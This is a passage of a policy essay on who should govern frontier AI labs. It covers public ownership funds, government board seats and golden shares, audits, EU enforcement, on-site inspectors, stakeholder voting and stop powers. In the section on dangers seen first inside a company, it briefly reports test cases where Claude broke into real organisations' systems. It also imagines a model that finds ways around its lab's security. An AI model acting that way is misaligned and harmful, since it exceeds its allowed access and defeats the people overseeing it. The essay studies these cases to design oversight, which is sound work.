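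The fund would also belong entirely to Anthropic. Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary, so the fund's 5% would probably carry no votes. Nobody outside the company would own anything until the fund paid out. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has settled who will choose the beneficiaries of the wealth they plan to share.

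The founders' separate pledge of 80% of their wealth covers Anthropic shares worth roughly $113 billion at the offer price. Anthropic says that the pledge, the fund and a company-matched employee donation scheme will together direct about 20% of its shares to public purposes. But the founders can decide when to give and to whom, and they could give away nearly everything they own without losing their 50.1% of the general vote.

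So a share of the proceeds can compensate people but doesn't represent them. Compensation may matter more than a vote to a worker who has lost her job. But a recipient who thinks the next model is dangerous has no way to stop it, and may lose money if someone else does. The same is true of the OpenAI Foundation's equity, though the Foundation also has votes. Elon Musk suggested that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public. Dividing $55 billion equally among the world's people would give each person less than $7, and the founders could still outvote all of them combined.

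The public could at least decide how to spend the money. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let 50 residents of Austria decide what to do with €25 million of her fortune. They were picked through a lottery that began with 10,000 invitations, and over six weekends they divided the money among 77 organisations. She had no veto. Anthropic could run its fund the same way. This would be a sensible first power for a lab to give a citizens' panel, because the members could choose charities without seeing trade secrets, and a bad grant does far less damage than a bad model release.

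## Should the state hold a share, a board seat or a veto?

A citizens' panel would have to be created, but most countries already have an elected government to act for the public. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that regulators could appoint directors or observers at AI labs, because protecting the public is ultimately the state's job. They would give the government one or a few seats, so that it gained information and some say without running the company.

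### Is the government the right representative?

The best argument for giving the government a role is that voters can remove it, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can vote out its trustees. A government can also bind every lab to the same rule, which no trustee or panel can do. But elections are a weak check on one small power, because people vote on prices, taxes and wars, and very few would change their vote over a president's appointment to a lab's board.

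A president with that power could misuse it, for instance by pressing a lab to make its chatbot describe him more favorably before an election. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also warn that governments could become the most dangerous actors if they start an AI arms race.

The state is also a customer of AI companies. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. If the government had held a seat on Anthropic's board that month, its director would have represented the other side of the dispute.

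Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, collected comments from senators who pointed to two more conflicts. Angus King asked whether a government would pass a rule that hurt a company it partly owned. Tim Kaine said that rival bidders for defence contracts already suspect the Pentagon of favouring companies in which it holds a stake. Kaine's worry seems stronger, because a rule that hurt the company would cost the government very little relative to its budget. If the government owned 10% of a lab worth $1 trillion and a safety rule cut the lab's value by 5%, it would lose $5 billion on paper, compared with federal spending of about $7 trillion a year.

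Foreigners cannot vote in American elections, so even an American government that represented its own voters perfectly would leave out most of the people a lab can harm. A citizens' panel made up only of Americans would leave them out too.

### What governments have done with seats, vetoes and shares

| Company | What the state received | What that let it decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Comsat, 1962 | Three of 15 board seats | Nothing |
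| US Steel, 2025 | One "golden share" and the right to name a director | Whether the company may take certain listed steps |
| Intel, 2025 | About 10% of the shares | Almost nothing |
| ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, 2021 | 1% of the shares and one of three board seats | Reportedly, what its Chinese platforms may show |

#### Comsat

Comsat was a private company that Congress created to run satellite communications. Under section 303 of the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, the president appointed three directors with the Senate's consent, telephone companies and other carriers elected six, and the remaining shareholders elected six. The president's appointees could therefore have settled any dispute between the two groups of shareholders.

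Section 303 gave these directors no veto and no instruction to put the public before the company. Presidents often picked business people. The White House (1975) announced the reappointment of Frederic Donner, a former head of General Motors. Jimmy Carter renominated Joan F. Tobin, the president of an investment business (*Communication Satellite Corporation Nomination of Joan F. Tobin*). A later nominee, Neal B. Freeman, was a television producer (White House, *Nomination of Neal B. Freeman*). They may have been good directors, but it isn't obvious that they added anything shareholders couldn't have found for themselves.

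The government's real power over Comsat came from section 201, not from its board seats. That section let the president supervise the company's dealings with foreign governments. The Federal Communications Commission approved the technical design of the satellites, regulated prices and decided whether Comsat could borrow money or issue more shares. The provision for the board seats lapsed on 17 March 2000, according to the U.S. Code.

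#### US Steel

A golden share gives its holder special rights, usually a veto, however small the stake. The American government received one when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025. The share pays no dividend. Without the president's consent, US Steel can't move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, send production abroad, cut its promised investment or close certain plants before agreed dates.

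The government used this power within three months. US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly told the company that Trump would block the plan, and the company dropped it. So a golden share can work without a formal veto.

However, closing a steel plant is easy to define and hard to hide. A golden share in an AI lab could similarly cover selling the company, moving model weights abroad or releasing a model that had crossed a danger threshold. The early decisions that matter, such as which tests to skip, would be much harder to list, and the government would need some way to learn about them. The US Steel share also shows that such a power can be tied to one person. While Trump is president, the rights belong to him or someone he names, and they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards.

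#### Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel in return for 9.9% of its shares. Most of the money came from grants that Intel had been awarded but had not yet received. The government got no board seat and no special right to information, and it promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business, which discourages a sale but doesn't forbid one.

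These terms give the public a share of the proceeds but hardly any say in how Intel is run. Trump had more influence before the government owned a stake. Two weeks before the deal, he publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, then changed his mind after meeting him. Intel warned investors that having the government as a shareholder might hurt its sales abroad, where it earned about three quarters of its revenue. An AI lab could also lose sales to foreign customers who feared that the US government would read their chats.

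#### ByteDance

Chinese state bodies have bought stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of several technology companies. A state-backed investor named one of the three directors of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, choosing an official with a background in internet regulation. The Financial Times reported that the subsidiary's articles of association gave him a say over strategy, mergers and senior appointments, as well as control over content. ByteDance has said that the arrangement doesn't affect TikTok outside China.

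The public does not know how he has used these powers. The Chinese government could already order companies to delete posts, so the seat probably gives it early knowledge and a chance to object before anything is published. Safety regulators would want the same from a seat at an AI lab, though it is equally useful for censorship.

### Proposals for public ownership in 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders made the most ambitious proposal on 18 June 2026. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would make every company with AI receipts above $200 million a year issue enough new shares to the government to give it half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Companies that also do other business, such as Google, would have to separate their AI business within 90 days. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign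 Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund a year could give every American more than $1,000.

A commission of seven would vote the shares and elect as many directors as it could. Those directors would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, and nobody could sue them for putting these goals ahead of profit.

Half the shares could give the commission more than half the power, although Fortune (2026) described an early version as giving the government "equal board seats". Under ordinary voting rules, the side with the most votes wins every seat, and some private shareholders never vote. If the commission cast 100 million votes and private shareholders cast 80 million, the commission could choose the whole board.

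At Anthropic, the government would receive new shares in proportion to each existing class, so it would apparently get a second Class T share beside the trust's and a second Class F share beside the founders'. If the commission and the trust disagreed over one of the trust's board seats, neither would have a majority of the Class T shares, and the sitting director would probably stay.

The commission's independence is doubtful. The president would nominate its members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader (four seats) and the Speaker of the House (three), and one party can hold all three offices. No party could have more than four commissioners, and the president could dismiss them only for cause, but Trump's removals at other agencies have weakened for-cause protection.

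The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that government directors with the same goals at every lab would coordinate the whole industry. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competitors, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this. However, labs complain that none of them can slow down alone, and a common owner could make them all slow down together. If courts treated this as coordination, the bill would ban the most useful thing its commission could do for safety.

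The bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call (2026). The Democrat John Fetterman also opposed the idea, calling it "communist", Chalfant (2026) reported in *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms*. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, limits itself to 10% of any listed company, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

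Smaller stakes have wider support. In early June Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take equity. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version would involve donating its shares to a public fund and that Anthropic was staying out. TAG24 reports that the treasury secretary wanted the shares to fund savings accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Wilkins and Tucker argued from the left in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends".

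Regular payments to households could make a government less willing to slow AI down. A 5% loss on a lab barely matters to the Treasury, but a household that expects $1,000 a year might well vote against a president whose safety rules cut that to $800.

### Rules that act on the board from outside

A government can tell a company how to run itself without owning any of it, as Comsat's regulators did. Recent American efforts have mostly been voluntary. In June 2026, for example, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

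#### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company promised four layers of protection:

- technical controls on its models, including controls to stop them hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives both sets of reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

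The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and nobody can go to court to enforce it. It does address a problem from the oversight cases, where managers never told the board about a danger, because a director who has received an auditor's warning can't easily claim ignorance afterwards. But the committee clause requires little of OpenAI or Anthropic, whose boards already have safety committees.

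The auditor clause is weaker than it looks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor, and presumably pays it. In November, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, described a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules might bring her customers, but the history of financial auditing supports her point. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for services other than auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a body to inspect the auditors of public companies.

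More federal action may follow. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by around the beginning of February 2027.

#### Audits required by law

Legislators have found it difficult to enact audit requirements. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to undergo yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, doesn't require an outsider to check labs' safety frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 does provide for audits of frontier developers.

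An auditor mainly checks whether a lab keeps its own promises. If the lab promised to test a model for hacking skills before release, an auditor can check whether it did. An auditor can do much less about a weak promise, and a yearly audit may come months after a dangerous decision.

#### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The Commission can demand documents, send independent experts to evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

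The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with yearly revenue of $60 billion could be fined up to $1.8 billion, well above the $400 million that the lab in the earlier example hoped to earn by not waiting three months.

The powers are only a few months old, so their deterrent effect is hard to judge. They also let Europeans protect themselves through officials who answer to them, which an American board seat would never do. But the act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and a lab may use its most capable model internally for months before then. Ball argues for regulating the company instead of the individual model so that oversight reaches models used only inside the lab, which would close much of the gap.

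#### Evaluators inside the building

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's first assessments began in November.

Evaluators who work inside a lab can see what a yearly auditor misses. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that these evaluators can look and warn but can't stop anything. They propose that labs say publicly whether any stop power has been used or tested under independent observation. By that standard, the access promised to evaluators is useful but doesn't give them control.

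### Who would act on a danger the company sees first?

Suppose a lab's newest model, which only its engineers can use, starts finding ways around the lab's security. Three engineers notice, but the lab wants to keep using the model because it speeds up their work.

Delaware law lets directors inspect company records for purposes related to their role, so a government director could demand the engineers' logs. But she would have to know there was something to ask about, and the board might not meet for weeks. The other directors could also outvote her if she persuaded none of them.

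She also can't freely warn the people who appointed her. A director owes loyalty to the company and must normally keep its secrets, and a warning might lower its share price or help its rivals. Delaware judges have sometimes presumed that an investor may see whatever its director sees. Whether a government could rely on that is untested, and a government with a seat but no shares would have a weaker claim. The Sanders bill would free directors to put public safety before profit, but the public reports it requires on their work would have to leave out important confidential information, probably including a dangerous test result.

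An inspector with legal powers owes the company no loyalty. At American nuclear power plants, federal inspectors work on site every day and can go almost anywhere without notice. They report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a reactor to shut down. An AI inspector in the same position could read the company's logs and ask the regulator for a halt the same day.

Inspectors can still fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, who had found many of its weaknesses but hadn't forced it to fix them. Good AI inspectors would also be hard to hire on government pay. Ball therefore doubts that a central regulator could keep up, and would rather have several private bodies compete under government supervision. Private bodies might attract better staff, but labs could choose the most lenient one.

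The incidents of 2026 count against relying on a board seat. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI did not grasp the wider significance of warning signs from May until an audit in July. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In both companies, the evidence was in technical records before managers understood it. A specialist searching those records might have found problems that a director reading the managers' summaries would have missed.

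An outside inspector is the better choice for this kind of danger, provided she works inside the lab and has a regulator's backing. Labs have already promised to admit evaluators, and a law could build on this by requiring those evaluators to report serious dangers to a regulator immediately and protecting them if the lab objected. The regulator could then order a halt that would end after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it. The short limit would make the power less useful to a president who wanted to punish a company, and the same rule would apply to every lab.

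A government observer on the board could make sure the inspector's reports reached the directors. The observer would not need a vote or shares. Other countries could ask to send inspectors too, and the US government would probably refuse at first. But Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites, where the secrets were at least as sensitive as a lab's.

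## Whose claim should prevail when they conflict?

A board with directors chosen by shareholders, employees, a trust and a citizens' panel would still have to reach a single decision on each issue. Adding parties makes it more likely that somebody will object to a bad decision, but it doesn't settle whose objection should win.

### One release, four answers

Suppose a lab owes its lenders $60 billion. If it spends a few more months making a new model safer, it will certainly be worth $100 billion. If it releases the model now, there is a 90% chance that the lab will be worth $130 billion, and a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves the lab worth nothing and costs people outside it $500 billion, uncompensated.

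The table gives the average result of each choice in billions of dollars, depending on whose gains and losses the board counts.

| Who counts | Delay | Release now | Better choice | Delay becomes better when the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 40 | 63 | Release | 42.9% |
| Lenders | 60 | 54 | Delay | 0% |
| The company as a whole | 100 | 117 | Release | 23.1% |
| Everyone | 100 | 67 | Delay | 4.8% |

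Shareholders get what is left after the company pays its lenders $60 billion, so they get $40 billion if the company waits and $70 billion if a release succeeds. The last row is the company's average of $117 billion minus the outsiders' average loss of $50 billion.

Between 4.8% and 23.1%, releasing the model makes the company more valuable but society as a whole poorer, so even honest, careful directors will make the wrong choice for the public if they serve only the company. Between 23.1% and 42.9%, a release also makes the company less valuable, but its shareholders still gain by risking the lenders' money.

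Making the lab liable for the damage wouldn't change any of these answers, because after a disaster it would have nothing to pay with. Compulsory insurance would make the shareholders prefer to wait, because a fair premium for $500 billion of cover would be $50 billion, which would cut their average payoff from releasing to $18 billion. But no insurer sells anything close to that much cover.

The last row also leaves out what users gain from having the model earlier. If that gain exceeded what they paid by more than $33 billion, releasing would be better overall. Two boards that care about everyone could still disagree about how large the gain is.

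### Can directors serve several goals?

The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2002) that managers with several goals have a scorecard "that gives no score". Without a rule for how much profit to give up for a job or a safer product, they can't choose between goals in a principled way, and nobody can judge how well they chose. Jensen wanted directors to pursue the company's long-run value, and to look after staff and customers as far as doing so increased that value.

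His objection applies to the lab. If directors have both goals and no rule for weighing them, they can justify releasing the model by citing the company's extra $17 billion, or delaying it by citing the $50 billion that outsiders don't lose. A chief executive who mainly wants to beat a rival could therefore use such a duty to defend a release.

But a precise score can measure the wrong thing. Jensen counted debt as well as shares in a company's value, so his test is the one in the third row of the table, and under it the lab would release. He accepted that this test can fail when a company's decisions harm outsiders and, like Hansmann and Kraakman, left that problem to governments.

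A board can also have two goals without the confusion Jensen described if it knows which comes first. The rule "Never release a model that can do X, and otherwise make the company as valuable as possible" gives directors a clear test on each question.

### Owners who want different things

Sharing ownership among different groups can also cause disagreements. Hansmann (2006) observed in *Ownership and Organizational Form* that when a company has more than a few owners, they nearly always want much the same thing. Farmers' marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, although handling several would spread their risks. Some law firms once divided profits among partners strictly by age, which gave nobody a financial reason to work harder but apparently avoided arguments.

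Owners with different interests argue more, and they may also make worse decisions. If 51 owners would each gain $1 from a plan and 49 would each lose $10, a majority vote would approve it even though the group as a whole would lose $439.

Hansmann admitted that he relied on casual observation and couldn't tell whether the arguing or the bad decisions did more harm. He also noted that two or three owners with different interests often manage well because they can negotiate. Anthropic's founders and its trust are closer to that case than to a cooperative of wheat growers and bakers. Hansmann defined owners as people who both control a firm and have a right to its profits. A director who represents the public and has no claim on the profits won't fight over how to divide them, though she may well fight over risk.

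A bigger gap in the theory is that it ignores losses to strangers. Under Hansmann's test, the best ownership arrangement is the one with the lowest total cost to a company's suppliers and customers, including its investors and staff. Suppose investor ownership costs these groups 40 and mixed ownership costs them 55. By this test, investor ownership is better. But if strangers would lose 50 under investor ownership and 20 under mixed ownership, the full totals are 90 and 75, so mixed ownership is better once strangers are counted.

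His explanation of nonprofits is more useful for thinking about people at risk from AI. Donors to a famine charity can't see whether their money bought food, and they are too scattered to run the charity themselves. Nonprofit status protects them by barring whoever controls the charity from keeping its profits. People a lab might harm are even more scattered than donors, so the same reasoning favours a guardian with no financial stake over a board seat for every affected group.

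### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't rule out

Voting can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to anyone's motives. For example, three directors might each rank three options for a new model.

| Director chosen by | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Release to everyone | Release to vetted customers | Delay |
| Employees | Release to vetted customers | Delay | Release to everyone |
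| The public | Delay | Release to everyone | Release to vetted customers |

The public's director ranks limited release to vetted customers last because she doesn't want a few large companies to have a powerful tool that nobody else can use. A majority of the board prefers full release to limited release, limited release to delay, and delay to full release. If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third will win.

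The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining people's rankings can always avoid this while also meeting some modest standards of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists the requirements, which in plain terms are:

- The result is always a proper ranking, never a circle.
- The method works whatever coherent rankings people start with.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
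- No single person always gets their way.
- The group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Easterbrook and Fischel used the theorem as a second argument for giving votes only to shareholders. They reasoned that shareholders all want profit, so their votes should produce consistent decisions, whereas a company with more varied voters might make contradictory decisions until it failed. Even Blair and Stout, who wanted directors to serve a company's whole team, gave a similar reason for letting only shareholders elect them.

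Hayden and Bodie (2009), in *Arrow's Theorem and the Exclusive Shareholder Franchise*, replied that every voting system fails at least one of Arrow's requirements. Limiting the vote to people who agree avoids circles by giving up the second requirement, and the defenders of shareholder voting had never justified that choice. Shareholders also don't all agree. In *The Argument from Arrow's Theorem* (2021), Hayden and Bodie added that even people with identical interests might disagree about which candidates would serve them best.

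The theorem also applies less widely than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes the very simplest cases, including a choice between two options, where an ordinary majority vote meets all the requirements. Circles also disappear if the directors disagree only about how long to wait and each prefers dates closer to their own favourite. If they want delays of zero, three and six months, three months beats any other proposal. German companies with employees on half the board seats have operated for decades without being brought down by inconsistent decisions.

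A lab should worry more about who sets the agenda, which is often the chief executive. A released model may be impossible to take back, so the first complete round of voting is final, and whoever chose the order of the votes may have chosen the result. Fixing the order in advance wouldn't make the outcome fairer, but it would stop managers from picking the order that suits them.

### Four ways to rank claims

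A company could rank its parties' claims in at least four ways, and they lead to different decisions about the $500 billion risk.

A public benefit corporation's board already has to balance the company's interests against those of outsiders. At a 10% risk, the company gains $17 billion on average from a release and outsiders lose $50 billion. The board will therefore delay the release if it gives a dollar lost by outsiders more than 34% of the weight of a dollar gained by the company. The law sets no weight, so a board can use 30% and release, or use 40% and delay, and comply either way. In practice, the weight may well be low. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* relays Hart and Zingales's view that boards drift towards profit even without a takeover threat, partly because they believe the law requires it.

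A company can instead give one aim strict priority on defined questions, as OpenAI's mission-only rule does for safety. Compliance is easier to check, because a director who mentions profit has broken the rule. But if the aim were only to avoid harm, the board would have to block any model with even a one in a million chance of causing it. The rule must therefore set an acceptable level of risk or let directors count a model's benefits to humanity, though counting benefits would let them argue for almost any decision.

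A veto may protect only the party that holds it. Suppose the lenders could block the release. The shareholders could offer to pay them $67 billion instead of $60 billion if it succeeded. On average, the lenders would then get slightly more than $60 billion and the shareholders about $57 billion, well above the $40 billion the shareholders would get by waiting. Both would agree to the release, and outsiders would face the same danger as without the veto. The company couldn't buy off a loyal representative of the outsiders so easily, because the outsiders' average loss is larger than the company's gain. But a representative who is blamed for disasters and gets no credit for useful models may block nearly every release.

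Finally, the directors' duty can shift as the danger rises, as a British board's duty does near insolvency. Below one danger level, directors would run the lab for its shareholders. Above it, they would have to give weight to outsiders, and above a second level, outsiders' safety would come first. This approach fits the example best because the right decision there depends on the risk.

The risk is hard to measure. Nobody can test a model and report a 4.8% chance of disaster, and the level of risk at which everyone should prefer to wait depends on the size of the harm. If a disaster would cost outsiders $5 trillion, waiting would be better at any risk above about 0.6%. The trigger for waiting would have to be something testers can observe, such as whether the model can break into a hospital's network without help.

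| Rule | What triggers it | Who needs which information | Who can enforce it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Nothing; it always applies | Directors need estimates of every party's gains and losses | Shareholders with large enough stakes |
| Priority for one aim | A published definition of the decisions it covers | Directors need test results before they decide | Attorneys general, in OpenAI's case |
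| Veto | A list of actions that need consent | The veto holder needs direct access to test results | The holder, in court |
| Shifting duty | Danger levels fixed in advance | Directors need results that managers can't edit | Nobody, because no such duty exists yet |

Balancing competing claims is good enough for most of a lab's decisions, such as setting prices or choosing where to build. But it is not strict enough when a model has crossed a serious danger level. In that case, the board should put outsiders' safety first, and somebody outside management should have to agree before the lab releases the model.

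### Who can say no?

None of these rules works if nobody knows who has the power to apply it. In *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues mostly leave aside whose interests should count, and concentrate on who can stop a decision. They want every lab to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the lab can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
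- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer includes a person's name, a date, a number that others can measure, and an honest statement of whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop.

The proposal has three stages. First, each lab publishes a "governance map" that shows who holds each stop power, who can override it, and who must hear about an override. A lab can do this alone. Second, a contract gives an outside supervisor the power to halt training runs above a set size, releases above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. The supervisor doesn't report to the chief executive and is paid from a fund that all participating labs contribute to. The third stage is legislation, because a lab can walk away from a contract.

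Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might benefit if labs took their advice. They also accept that the theories they draw on don't prove the measures would work.

#### A release

Authority over releases at OpenAI is fairly easy to map. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates then decides whether it is safe enough. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release. The public still doesn't know whether anyone could override the committee in an emergency.

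A map of Anthropic's governance would tell outsiders more, because they know less about it. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement for the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. If the board doesn't make that decision, who elects the directors will have little effect on it.

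#### A pause in training

OpenAI's managers stopped training their most capable models in September 2026, so they evidently have that power. A map would also have to show who can stop training when managers want to continue, and who decides when it can restart. The safety committee's power over releases doesn't establish either, though its unpublished contract might.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs publish two durations for each new model: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to finish a review whose scope was set in advance. Suppose a lab builds a model every four months and one team needs six months to review each. When the third model is ready, at month 12, the team has finished reviewing only the first. If the lab had promised not to begin a third model until the team had reviewed the first, it would have had to wait from month 8 to month 10. The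 two durations show whether reviews are falling behind, but not whether a model is safe, since a slow review isn't necessarily better than a quick one.

#### A sale of the company

The paper doesn't discuss the sale of a company, although a new owner could undo every other arrangement. The Foundation could veto a sale of OpenAI. At Anthropic, the founders would probably decide once the board had agreed, with the trust entitled at most to advance notice.

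A sale takes months and already needs formal consent, so it is the easiest of the three decisions to map. The map's entry for a sale should also cover transfers of model weights, since a company can transfer its most dangerous asset without selling itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues say the supervisor's contract should cover a lab that withdraws or restructures. The contract should also bind any buyer.

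An accurate map of who holds power in a company can still mislead. A map of OpenAI drawn just before its board dismissed Sam Altman would have correctly shown that the board could dismiss him, but not that the staff could force it to take him back. It therefore matters whether anyone has tested a power. A lab could run a drill in which the person named as able to halt training orders a halt and an outside observer times how long it takes, but it couldn't rehearse a staff revolt.

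### Would a careful lab lose to its rivals?

Restraint takes time and money, so a lab that accepts it may fall behind one that doesn't. If the careless lab then builds the most powerful models, the other lab's restraint may not have protected anyone.

The objection is sometimes right. In the release example, delay leaves everyone together $33 billion better off only if it removes the danger. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, some of the harm will happen anyway. Waiting costs the company $17 billion on average, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 34% of the outsiders' expected $50 billion loss. If waiting also costs the company $10 billion in lost customers, it has to prevent more than 54%.

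Delaying a model's release is hardest to defend when people can already buy a similar model. The leading lab can defend a delay most easily, because rivals learn from its releases and its delay may slow them down too.

How much a lab gives up also depends on the kind of restraint. It gives up very little by publishing a governance map, which reveals nothing to competitors about how a model works. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that the more burdensome commitments, on training and release, take effect only after a set number of labs have signed, as in some treaties. A lab that signed early would give up nothing until then, though it could still lose ground to labs that never signed.

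Rosenbacke and colleagues also expect careful labs to attract customers. A hospital has to justify its decisions to patients and a bank to its regulator, so both can use a model sooner if they can show who checked it. That is plausible, but they offer no sales figures. They admit that careful labs will attract customers only if buyers, insurers and investors insist on answers, and that otherwise the first lab to act pays for better governance and gets nothing in return.

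OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown enormously under unusual governance, so having an overseer doesn't ruin a lab. But there is no public evidence that either overseer has made its company give up a large profit, so their success is weak evidence of what serious restraint would cost.

A law that binds every lab in a country doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others, but it can still put them at a disadvantage to labs abroad. Dario Amodei has said that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. Europe's rules partly avoid this problem because they apply to any model sold there, wherever its developer is based, but they don't cover a model that a foreign developer uses only at home.

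The objection is also easy to abuse, because every lab can point to the others. A lab that uses this objection to justify a release should have to tell its overseer which rival model it means and how much of the harm would happen even if the lab waited.
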